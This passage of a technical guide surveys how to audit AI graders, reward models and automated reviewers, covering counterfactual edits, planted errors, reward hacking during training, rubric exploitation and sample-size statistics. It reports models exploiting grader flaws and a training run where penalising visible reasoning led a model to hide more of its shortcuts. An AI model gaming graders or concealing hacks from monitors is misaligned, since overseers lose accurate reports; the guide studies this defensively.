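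The team then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had the added feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 points for flattery, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did and the training overcorrected. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the original bias or the improvement.

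### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Editing an answer's content tests whether the judge's verdict depends on the answer at all. Bagaria and colleagues had found that the rubric's wording predicted their judge's verdicts. To rule out the possibility that this was because some criteria are harder to meet than others, they kept the criterion fixed and changed whether the answer met it. For each of 500 HealthBench conversations, a small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded both. The table shows its verdicts on the 493 valid pairs.

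| | Violating answer marked "met" | Violating answer marked "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfying answer marked "met"** | 107 | 186 |
| **Satisfying answer marked "not met"** | 88 | 112 |

The verdict flipped as expected in 186 pairs, or 37.7%. That is poor, though better than the 25% expected from guessing at random on each answer. The judge marked the criterion as met for 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones, so its verdicts depended partly on the answers.

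In 88 pairs, the judge approved the violating answer and rejected the satisfying one. A judge that relied only on the rubric's wording would have given both answers the same verdict, because the wording was the same for both. These pairs must come from the judge's misreadings, random variation or faulty answers from Mistral-7B. Only the 219 pairs with identical verdicts fit the theory that the judge ignores the answer, and the same kinds of error could have produced many of those too.

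In another test, on 1,000 conversations, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers from a Llama model. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the original and the reversed criterion as unmet (82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama).

An evaluator can be right to mark both a criterion and its opposite "unmet". An answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". An auditor should instead pair the first criterion with its true complement, "does not recommend antibiotics", so that exactly one of the two is met.

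Both experiments used the same small judge as the rubric-only test, and an even older small model wrote the edits. The researchers inspected the edits by hand but did not report how many were faulty. They also sampled the models' outputs with considerable randomness and did not report how often the judge changed its verdict on an identical input. The flip rates are therefore weak evidence about current judges, but the experiments would be inexpensive to repeat with a stronger judge and a better editor.

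### Planting errors in scientific papers

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) applied the content test to whole papers. Dycke and Gurevych used a language model to edit copies of 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing so that the results no longer supported the claims. In one paper, "outperforms text-only baselines" became "outperforms all existing models". Other copies received only neutral edits, such as British spelling or a new layout. Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the copies.

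The flaws and the neutral edits did not differ significantly in their effect on any reviewer's score, tone or number of comments about soundness. To check that the analysis could detect an effect, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the analysis clearly detected the difference. But the real reviews varied a lot even after neutral edits, so the analysis could have missed a small effect. The models were also early ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1.

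Later models find many planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered mathematics, numbers, citations and general inconsistencies. The table shows the share of astrophysics errors that each of three models found when given a one-sentence request for a review and when given long, detailed instructions.

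| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The team's own system, Skepthical, which runs code and retrieves the cited papers, found 70.6%. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% and Skepthical found 76.7%, but the difference was not significant. Two small models trained on reviewing data found less than 3% in either field. A result for one AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both receive the same prompt.

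A system can achieve a high detection rate by flagging everything. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each system on unedited copies, where most had false-positive rates below 10%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) did not measure false positives. The best system in that study, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 errors in ten psychology papers but made 512 comments. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments too.

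Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. Harder ones came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure had been calculated. Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions. This matters for medical evaluators because an answer with no false statements can still be dangerous if it leaves out when to call an ambulance. An auditor should therefore plant omissions as well as false statements.

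Zubeldia et al. and Litvak counted an error as found if the review mentioned it, whereas Dycke and Gurevych also looked for a change in the score. A reviewer can mention an error and still give the paper the same score. If a conference or training program uses only the score, the auditor has to measure how much the score falls.

### Rewriting papers without changing the science

Two studies applied the style test to papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers, once in a more confident style and once in a more hedged one. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. Confident wording had a strong, consistent advantage. The difference between wording typical of native and non-native English writers had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

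*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to rewrite 120 papers in two opposite directions along each of six dimensions. Five language models reviewed the papers. The table shows the average change in overall score from the original version to the rewrite.

| What the rewrite changed | More of it | Less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
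| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Interpreting these results requires editing each feature in both directions. More assertive claims and clearer signposting both raised scores by 0.19, so a study that made only these edits would have found the two equally influential. But less signposting also raised scores slightly, which suggests that part of the gain came from having a language model rewrite the paper at all. Less assertive claims lowered scores by 0.35, so the reviewers did respond to assertiveness.

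The effect also depended on the reviewer and the rewriter. Averaged over the six "less" rewrites, Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by 0.29 to 0.37, depending on the rewriter and the prompt, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed its scores. Emphasising favourable comparisons raised scores more when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting than when GPT-5.5 did, so an auditor who uses a single rewriter could underestimate the problem. Prompting the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to style.

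After rewriting, low-scoring papers tended to score higher and high-scoring papers lower. Some of this change may come from the chance effect that inflates the spurious score, since a paper with an unusually low first score will probably score higher the next time, whatever the edit.

Several studies cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that human reviewers respond to writing style too. To find out whether an AI reviewer is worse than people in this respect, an auditor needs human scores for the same rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues collected for short answers.

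### When an edit changes more than one thing

An edit can mislead if it changes several features at once. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, suspected that their melanoma networks responded to black corners in skin photographs. In a collection where most images had such corners, one set of networks correctly classified only 30.9% of the benign moles. After the team cropped out the corners, the figure rose to 65.8%, while melanoma detection barely changed. But Maron and colleagues point out that cropping also changes the resolution and can cut off part of the lesion.

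Cropping probably had a similar side effect in the study of skin markings. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms and the unmarked ones produced 17. Removing ink can't explain that difference, because the unmarked images had no ink. A suitable control is to crop images that never contained the cue. If the results improve there too, the cropping itself is partly responsible.

Text edits have the same problem. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' original answers says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which adds useful advice as well as length. Hedging can change content too, because "the drug may reduce deaths" is a weaker claim than "the drug reduces deaths".

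An edit may also be stronger in one direction than the other. Macharla Vasu and colleagues began with papers that had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions were much further from the originals. The reviewers may have penalised unusually heavy hedging more than they rewarded confidence. Comparing each version with the original would help separate the two effects.

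An evaluator may also react to an edited sentence because it is awkward, not because it contains an error. To correct for this, the auditor can have the same language model make a harmless change in the same place and subtract its effect from the effect of the error. The ink on the skin didn't have this problem because it was a real mark, photographed in the ordinary way.

Software checks catch only some faulty edits. Li and colleagues' program checked that citations, equations and labels were preserved in the rewriting, but they relied mainly on instructions to the rewriter to preserve the meaning of the prose. Alharbi kept each planted error detectable by leaving the contradicting evidence elsewhere in the paper. Without that evidence, a reviewer could miss an error simply because nothing in the paper revealed it.

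Experts can judge whether an edit did what the auditor intended. Three researchers checked a sample of Dycke and Gurevych's planted flaws and judged that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% changed no more than necessary. Their agreement about the damage was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 90.2% is uncertain.

*Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice flawed experiment designs, uses a better procedure. Human reviewers see the original and the flawed design side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. Clinicians could check edited medical answers in the same way. Their choices would show how often experts notice the error unaided, and their ratings would identify the edits the auditor should discard.

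## What changes when a model is trained against the evaluator

The tests described so far use a fixed set of scans or answers. That works for imaging, because next month's radiographs will look much like this month's, and for an evaluator that only grades finished work. But when developers train a model on an evaluator's scores, the model's answers change. The model can learn to exploit the evaluator's flaws, which is called reward hacking, and a flaw that hardly mattered in the audit set can become serious.

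### How a small preference grows

In one common training method, the model writes perhaps eight answers to each question, the evaluator scores them, and a training program makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Suppose all eight are equally good, but one is longer and scores 0.02 more because the evaluator slightly favours length. The program usually divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's spread, so when only one score differs, a gap of 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 2. The model becomes a little more likely to write long answers. In the next round more of the eight are long, the longest tends to score highest, and this repeats over hundreds of rounds.

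Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal end point of such training has a simple formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model change more. If two kinds of answer are equally good but one scores higher by d, training multiplies the odds of that kind by e^(d/β). The table applies this formula to two invented cues.

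| Cue | Share of answers before training | Score advantage | Share after, β = 0.2 | Share after, β = 0.1 | Share after, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 10% | 0.2 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| Rare phrase | 0.1% | 1.0 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |

An advantage of 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale means that the evaluator favours the long answer only 55% of the time, a bias that an audit could easily miss. But with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of long answers from 10% to 45%.

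The rare phrase has a larger advantage, but an audit set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of not containing it. After training, the phrase could appear in nearly every answer. Real training may stop before the phrase becomes that common, and training can't reinforce a phrase that the model never writes.

The table also shows why pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to the effects of training. Doubling all of an evaluator's scores leaves every ranking, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. But in training, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, which moves each cue one column to the right.

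### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

The obvious way to stop answers from getting longer is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the evaluator. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and repeated each training run four times.

As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but it became a worse predictor of whether an answer was correct, and its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels,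 so the penalty caused these changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias pushes training towards another cue correlated with the first. Hedging takes extra words, and Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised hedged answers heavily in step one. Dropping the hedges therefore raises the score both by shortening the answer and by avoiding that penalty.

The experiment does not prove that this is the whole explanation. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy directly. The strongest penalty was also so steep that saving 34 tokens added 2.7 points, a gap that corresponds to a 94% preference on the Bradley-Terry scale. A milder penalty might have done less harm.

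Correlated cues can warn of substitution, but they do not guarantee it. The same researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, models given a length penalty did not give in to users significantly more often, although this correlation suggested that the penalty might make them more sycophantic.

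### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a repair

A repair can improve the trained model's answers, shift its reliance to another cue, or overcorrect and remove something useful. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these outcomes can look identical on a fixed test set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it.

The outcome of training against an evaluator depends on the model being trained. Suppose one model's short answers tend to be overconfident and another's do not. A length penalty will make the first model more overconfident but not the second. The evaluator and the test set are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

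To tell the outcomes apart, the auditor has to compare models trained with and without the repair, measuring the quality of their answers and the other suspected cues. If quality rises and the other cues don't change, the repair has worked. If quality and confidence both rise, the repair has helped but introduced a new problem. If quality falls and the other cues don't change, that suggests overcorrection. These conclusions apply only to the cues the auditor measured.

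Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that the bias had been fixed. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not track the other cues, and the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the resulting answers.

### Training with medical and scientific rubrics

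A rubric seems harder to exploit than a single score, because the model has to meet specific criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Either GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b marked the answers during training. As a reference, three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

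At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit:

exploitation rate = new credits that all three reference judges reject / all new credits

Each credit counts in proportion to the criterion's points. Since a single dissenting judge is enough to excuse a credit, the rate is conservative.

| Field | Grader used in training | Agreement with reference before training | Exploitation rate during training |
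|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Agreement covers all criteria, while the exploitation rate covers only new credits, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The rise in the exploitation rate during training is the clearer evidence of reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reference on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong according to the reference judges.

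The kinds of error hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. In 36% of the errors, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. An auditor could therefore look for these errors before training begins, though they may become more frequent later.

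Training with a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, did not solve the problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the judges were AI models, so experts still need to check the result.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to the way rubrics add up points. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

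When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. But length does not explain the whole loss, because cutting the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness.

The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An auditor can run the same test with the edits from step six to find the easiest ways to gain points.

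The results for science are less clear. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's answer in 90.3% of pairs when judging without a rubric, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%. Without expert ratings, these results can't show whether training helped.

### Repairs in imaging and in reward models

The table compares repairs from both fields, using the best available measure of each benefit and cost.

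| Repair | What improved | What it cost or left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pneumonia rates at two hospitals (Zech and colleagues) | AUC at a third hospital was 0.732, against 0.641 with very unequal rates | AUC at the original hospitals was 0.739, against 0.899 |
| Cropping black corners from skin images (Maron and colleagues) | Benign moles correctly classified rose from 30.9% to 65.8% | Melanoma detection barely changed, but cropping can remove part of a lesion |
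| Reweighting preference pairs (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points | Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, and harmless questions that sound dangerous became a problem |
| Subtracting the effect of length from the score (retest by Lamparth and colleagues) | Average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 | Length preferences among answers to the same question often reversed or grew |
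| Removing directions from the activations (Fein and colleagues) | Biases about length, hedging and position shrank | Sycophancy and sensitivity to model style remained |
| Switching off formatting features (Sun and colleagues) | Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average | Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same |

Balancing the training data stops the cue from predicting the label. The AUC lost at the original hospitals had come from recognising the hospital, so an auditor should not reject a repair just because it lowers the score on the old test set. The model can still use any cue that nobody balanced.

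Feature disentanglement is another approach, meant to separate the disease from the cue inside the network. Training divides the internal features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for the cue, and penalises the network when the first part carries information about the cue. This requires labels for the cue. If the cue and the disease nearly always occur together, researchers also can't determine from the data which features belong to the disease and which to the cue. Reward models have the same problem with length and completeness. Even if length were cleanly separated, the model being trained could still exploit confidence or flattery.

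Length bias can be corrected at scoring time, without retraining. The method that Lamparth and colleagues retested fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward, then subtracts the curve from each score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward across all answers. But training and selection compare answers to the same question, and within questions the four newer of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. In one case, accuracy on these problems fell by 3.6 points when the corrected reward model chose the best of several answers.

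Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's activations. For length, they averaged the activations for verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of each new answer:

corrected activations = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far the activations point in the verbose direction. Removing it narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers without significantly reducing accuracy on RewardBench2. The same method worked for hedging and did not simply reverse the bias. After the correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them incorrectly.

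This method did not correct sycophancy, probably because no single direction captures it. When Lamparth and colleagues retested the length correction by using each reward model to select answers, quality improved with four of the five models but not with the fifth, which is why a correction needs testing on the answers the corrected model selects.

### Changing how a rubric awards points

When a score is a weighted sum of criteria, a model that misses an emergency referral can make up for it with points for easier advice. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for the referral, a reminder to drink fluids and a note about rest. An answer with only the last two scores 2/3. If the three criteria count only when all are met, the same answer scores 0.

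*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped criteria in this way and added a condition that voids each group, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, including accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 62.6% |
| Grouped criteria with voiding conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 | 65.1% |

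Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the points were combined caused part of the loss. The full method still left appropriateness well below the untrained model's. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores, so clinicians might find a different balance between them.

Other repairs reduce the reward for padding. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compares ordinary yes-or-no marking with a three-way scheme that deducts points for incorrect content. Yes-or-no marking produced higher training rewards (0.780 to 0.802, against 0.751 to 0.753) but a lower average score on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). *Eat Your Precision* (2026) trains for precision as well as coverage of the rubric. In comparisons judged without a rubric, this raised the win rate from 10.6% to 68.0% in medicine and from 42.5% to 61.5% in science. The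 size of the medical gain suggests that coverage alone was a very poor objective.

### Penalising what the auditor can see

Some repairs target a visible sign of bad behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

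According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% refers to how often words related to reward hacking appeared, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to 46.

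This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty suppressed them. An auditor who counted only the mentions in the penalized run would have concluded that the model was improving.

The same could happen with graded medical answers. If an evaluator deducts points for the phrase "studies show" without a source, the model may learn to make the same unsupported claim in different words. It is safer to check the claim against a source and not penalise the phrase, so that the phrase remains useful as a warning sign.

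### Auditing again after training

The auditor should repeat the audit on the trained model's answers and compare them with the original model's answers to the same questions. The comparison should cover quality, length, stated confidence, agreement with the user and any other cue from step one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting models from different families, since a repair that works for one may fail for another.

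Auditors can preview the effects of training with less compute by having the original model write many answers to each question and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. If 10% of answers contain a cue, a set of 16 has an 81% chance of including at least one. A cue much more common in the chosen answers than in the rest is likely to become more common in training. This preview can miss very rare cues, so it does not replace the later audit.

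If a repair lowers quality, the auditor can try it at partial strength. An improvement at half strength would mean the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the repair has probably removed legitimate information along with the bias.

Some tests have to stay out of training. They could use criteria from physicians who did not write the training rubric, or comparisons in which the judge is given no rubric. The judge should also come from a different model family than the training grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the grader's own family detected a smaller loss of appropriateness than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Developers who repeatedly use a reserved test to choose between versions are in effect training on it, so they need a new one for the final check.

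Developers can also use reserved tests to decide when to stop training. With the weak medical grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline was not visible in the training reward, so developers should save earlier versions of the model.

The same study describes a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and software compares the log-probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The difference correlated with the reference judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. It can suggest when learning has stalled, but it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric.

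Finally, experts should score a sample of the trained model's highest-scoring answers, because answers that exploit the evaluator's flaws tend to be among them. The evaluator may no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones at the top of its scale. In *ConRub-Med*, the share of questions on which all the model's answers tied rose from 2.8% to 7.7% during training, and by the end 85% of those ties were at the maximum score. The auditor should mix the top answers with random ones from the trained and original models and hide the scores and sources from the experts. If the experts rate the top answers no higher than the random ones, the auditor should look for what the top answers have in common, add it to the list of cues and test for it with a counterfactual edit.

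## Ordering the tests, sizing the samples and reporting the result

Few auditors have the time or access to run every test, so it makes sense to start with those that need only the evaluator's existing verdicts. A clear failure there can end the audit before anyone pays for new expert ratings. If the evaluator passes, the audit continues, because each test can miss shortcuts that another would reveal.

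### Which tests the auditor's access allows

| What the auditor has | Possible tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts and expert ratings | Simple baselines, accuracy by subgroup, matched pairs | Good records |
| Permission to submit answers | Repeat grading, empty answers, missing or swapped questions, edited answers | Evaluator fees, and experts to check the edits |
| New answers and new experts | Another specialty, institution or writer model | Expert time |
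| The training data | Retraining on shuffled answers or rebalanced pairs | Computing |
| The model's internals | Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders | Specialist skill |

Auditors can usually run only the tests in the first three rows on commercial judges. The test in the last row mainly identifies possible causes to test further, so it is most useful when a grader fails for unknown reasons.

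The empty-answer test takes little effort and is easy to overlook. Gumus sent a judge every rubric criterion with a blank answer, so every verdict should have been "not met". On 14 of 30 questions, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer because it treated the blank answer as a refusal. After Gumus reworded that criterion, all 745 criteria passed.

Before running any tests, the auditor should set aside some expert-rated cases for the final check. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading a judge's disagreements with experts and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning. The auditor can no longer use those cases to measure how well the judge works.

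### An invented audit

This example is invented. A company has trained a reward model to choose the better of two answers to a patient's question, and gives the auditor the model's training data. Clinicians have picked the better answer in 1,000 pairs, each for a different question. Answer length is first on the auditor's list of suspected cues.

| Test | Pairs | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
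| All pairs | 1,000 | 86% | 84% to 88% |
| Better answer is longer | 700 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Better answer is shorter | 300 | 65% | 59% to 70% |
| Both groups weighted equally | 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 83% |
| Grader retrained on shuffled words | 1,000 | 62% | 59% to 65% |
| New specialty | 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

The grader's 86% accuracy depends on the longer answer being better in 70% of the pairs. Where length does not predict quality, the longer answer is better in only half the pairs, and the grader's expected accuracy falls to (95% + 65%) / 2 = 80%. The bias also distorts comparisons between systems. If two systems are equally good but one always writes the longer answer, that system would win (95% + 35%) / 2 = 65% of the time with this grader, instead of half.

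The imaging formula estimates accuracy on new sources by subtracting the shuffled-word grader's margin above chance, which gives 86 − (62 − 50) = 74%. The 75% measured in the new specialty is close to this estimate, but with only 200 pairs, it would be consistent with any estimate from 69% to 80%. The formula also assumes that the cues don't help on new sources, but length may well predict quality in the new specialty too.

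The retrained grader's 62% is suspiciously low, because shuffling words leaves length unchanged and always choosing the longer answer would be right on 70% of the pairs. Either the grader learned poorly or length was a weaker cue in its training data than in these pairs. Using 70% instead of 62% in the formula lowers the estimate to 66%.

A different mix of pairs could also produce the 75%. If the longer answer is better in only a third of the new pairs, a grader that is still right on 95% of those pairs and 65% of the rest will score 75% overall. The auditor therefore also has to split the new specialty's results by whether the longer answer is better.

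Next, the auditor randomly selects 200 of the pairs the grader got right and makes two versions of the worse answer in each. One adds padding and headings, and the other is a neutral rewrite of the same length. Clinicians confirm that the medical content is unchanged. The padded version reverses 44 verdicts (22%, interval 17% to 28%) and the neutral one reverses 10 (5%, interval 3% to 9%).

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two. Because both edits used the same pairs, its interval depends on how many verdicts only one of the edits reversed. Suppose six pairs flipped under both, leaving 38 that flipped only with padding and 4 only with the neutral rewrite. Arawjo's simulations favour the Bonett-Price interval for small paired samples of this kind, which adds one imaginary pair to each of those two counts:

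difference = (39 − 5) / 202 = 0.168

margin = 1.96 × √((39/202 + 5/202 − 0.168²) / 202) = 0.060

The auditor can conclude that padding and headings together reverse about 17 in every 100 correct verdicts (interval 11 to 23), beyond those reversed by rewriting alone. The experiment cannot separate the effect of padding from that of headings. It also does not show that length explains the whole 30-point gap between the groups, since pairs in which the better answer is shorter may be harder in other ways.

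### How many cases a subgroup needs

For an accuracy p measured on n cases, the simplest 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If many auditors each drew a fresh sample and calculated this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. With 50 cases and 60% accuracy, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136, or about 14 points. The interval therefore runs from 46%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 74%.

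| Cases in the subgroup | Margin at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. In the invented audit, a 5-point margin for pairs in which the shorter answer is better would take about 370 such pairs, and the auditor would need more than 1,200 random pairs to find that many. The auditor cannot select these pairs in advance, because nobody knows which answer is better until the experts have rated both. Choosing pairs in which a weaker model wrote the longer answer would raise the share in which the shorter answer is better.

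The simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a grader is right on 10 cases out of 10, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The invented audit uses Wilson intervals for its single proportions. Arawjo recommends them too and, for samples of fewer than 100 cases, advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, because most versions were too narrow. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test of clinical questions that guidelines do not cover, reports a Wilson interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for experts' agreement with its judge, a width that corresponds to only about 85 graded answers.

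A large sample can contain very few cases of one class. The external hospital in Zech and colleagues' study supplied 3,807 radiographs, but only 39 showed pneumonia, and one scanner group in the MedCLIP study had only four collapsed lungs. Moving one sick patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 1/39, or about 0.03, for the hospital and by 0.25 for the scanner group. For a rubric grader, failed criteria are usually the scarce class.

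Related cases also carry less information than independent ones. Suppose the 1,000 pairs had come from 250 questions, four pairs each, with a correlation of 0.3 between the grader's successes on the same question. They would then carry as much information as about 526 independent pairs, which is 1,000 divided by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. Gumus allows for this by resampling whole source reviews instead of single questions. That study also set 0.07, on its 0-to-1 scale, as the smallest difference worth ranking. The largest gap between two systems with open access to the literature was 0.056, so the study ranked none of them.

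*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that studies typically do not justify the size of their validation samples, and gives formulas for choosing it.

### False alarms from a long list of cues

If an auditor tests 20 harmless cues independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each cue needs a p-value below 0.0025. The invented grader's 30-point length gap is about ten times its standard error and easily meets this threshold. If the auditor also found an 8-point gap for bullet points, with a p-value of 0.03, that gap would remain unconfirmed until tested on fresh pairs.

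The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when cues overlap, as length and headings do. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which accounts for the overlap.

An auditor who picks the best of several prompts for a judge runs a similar risk. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support messages and found that the top scorer on 20 messages was not the best prompt 43% of the time. With proper corrections, samples of 20 messages were enough to rule out the worst prompt only 3% of the time, while samples of 80 were enough 97% of the time.

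### Correcting a judge's scores

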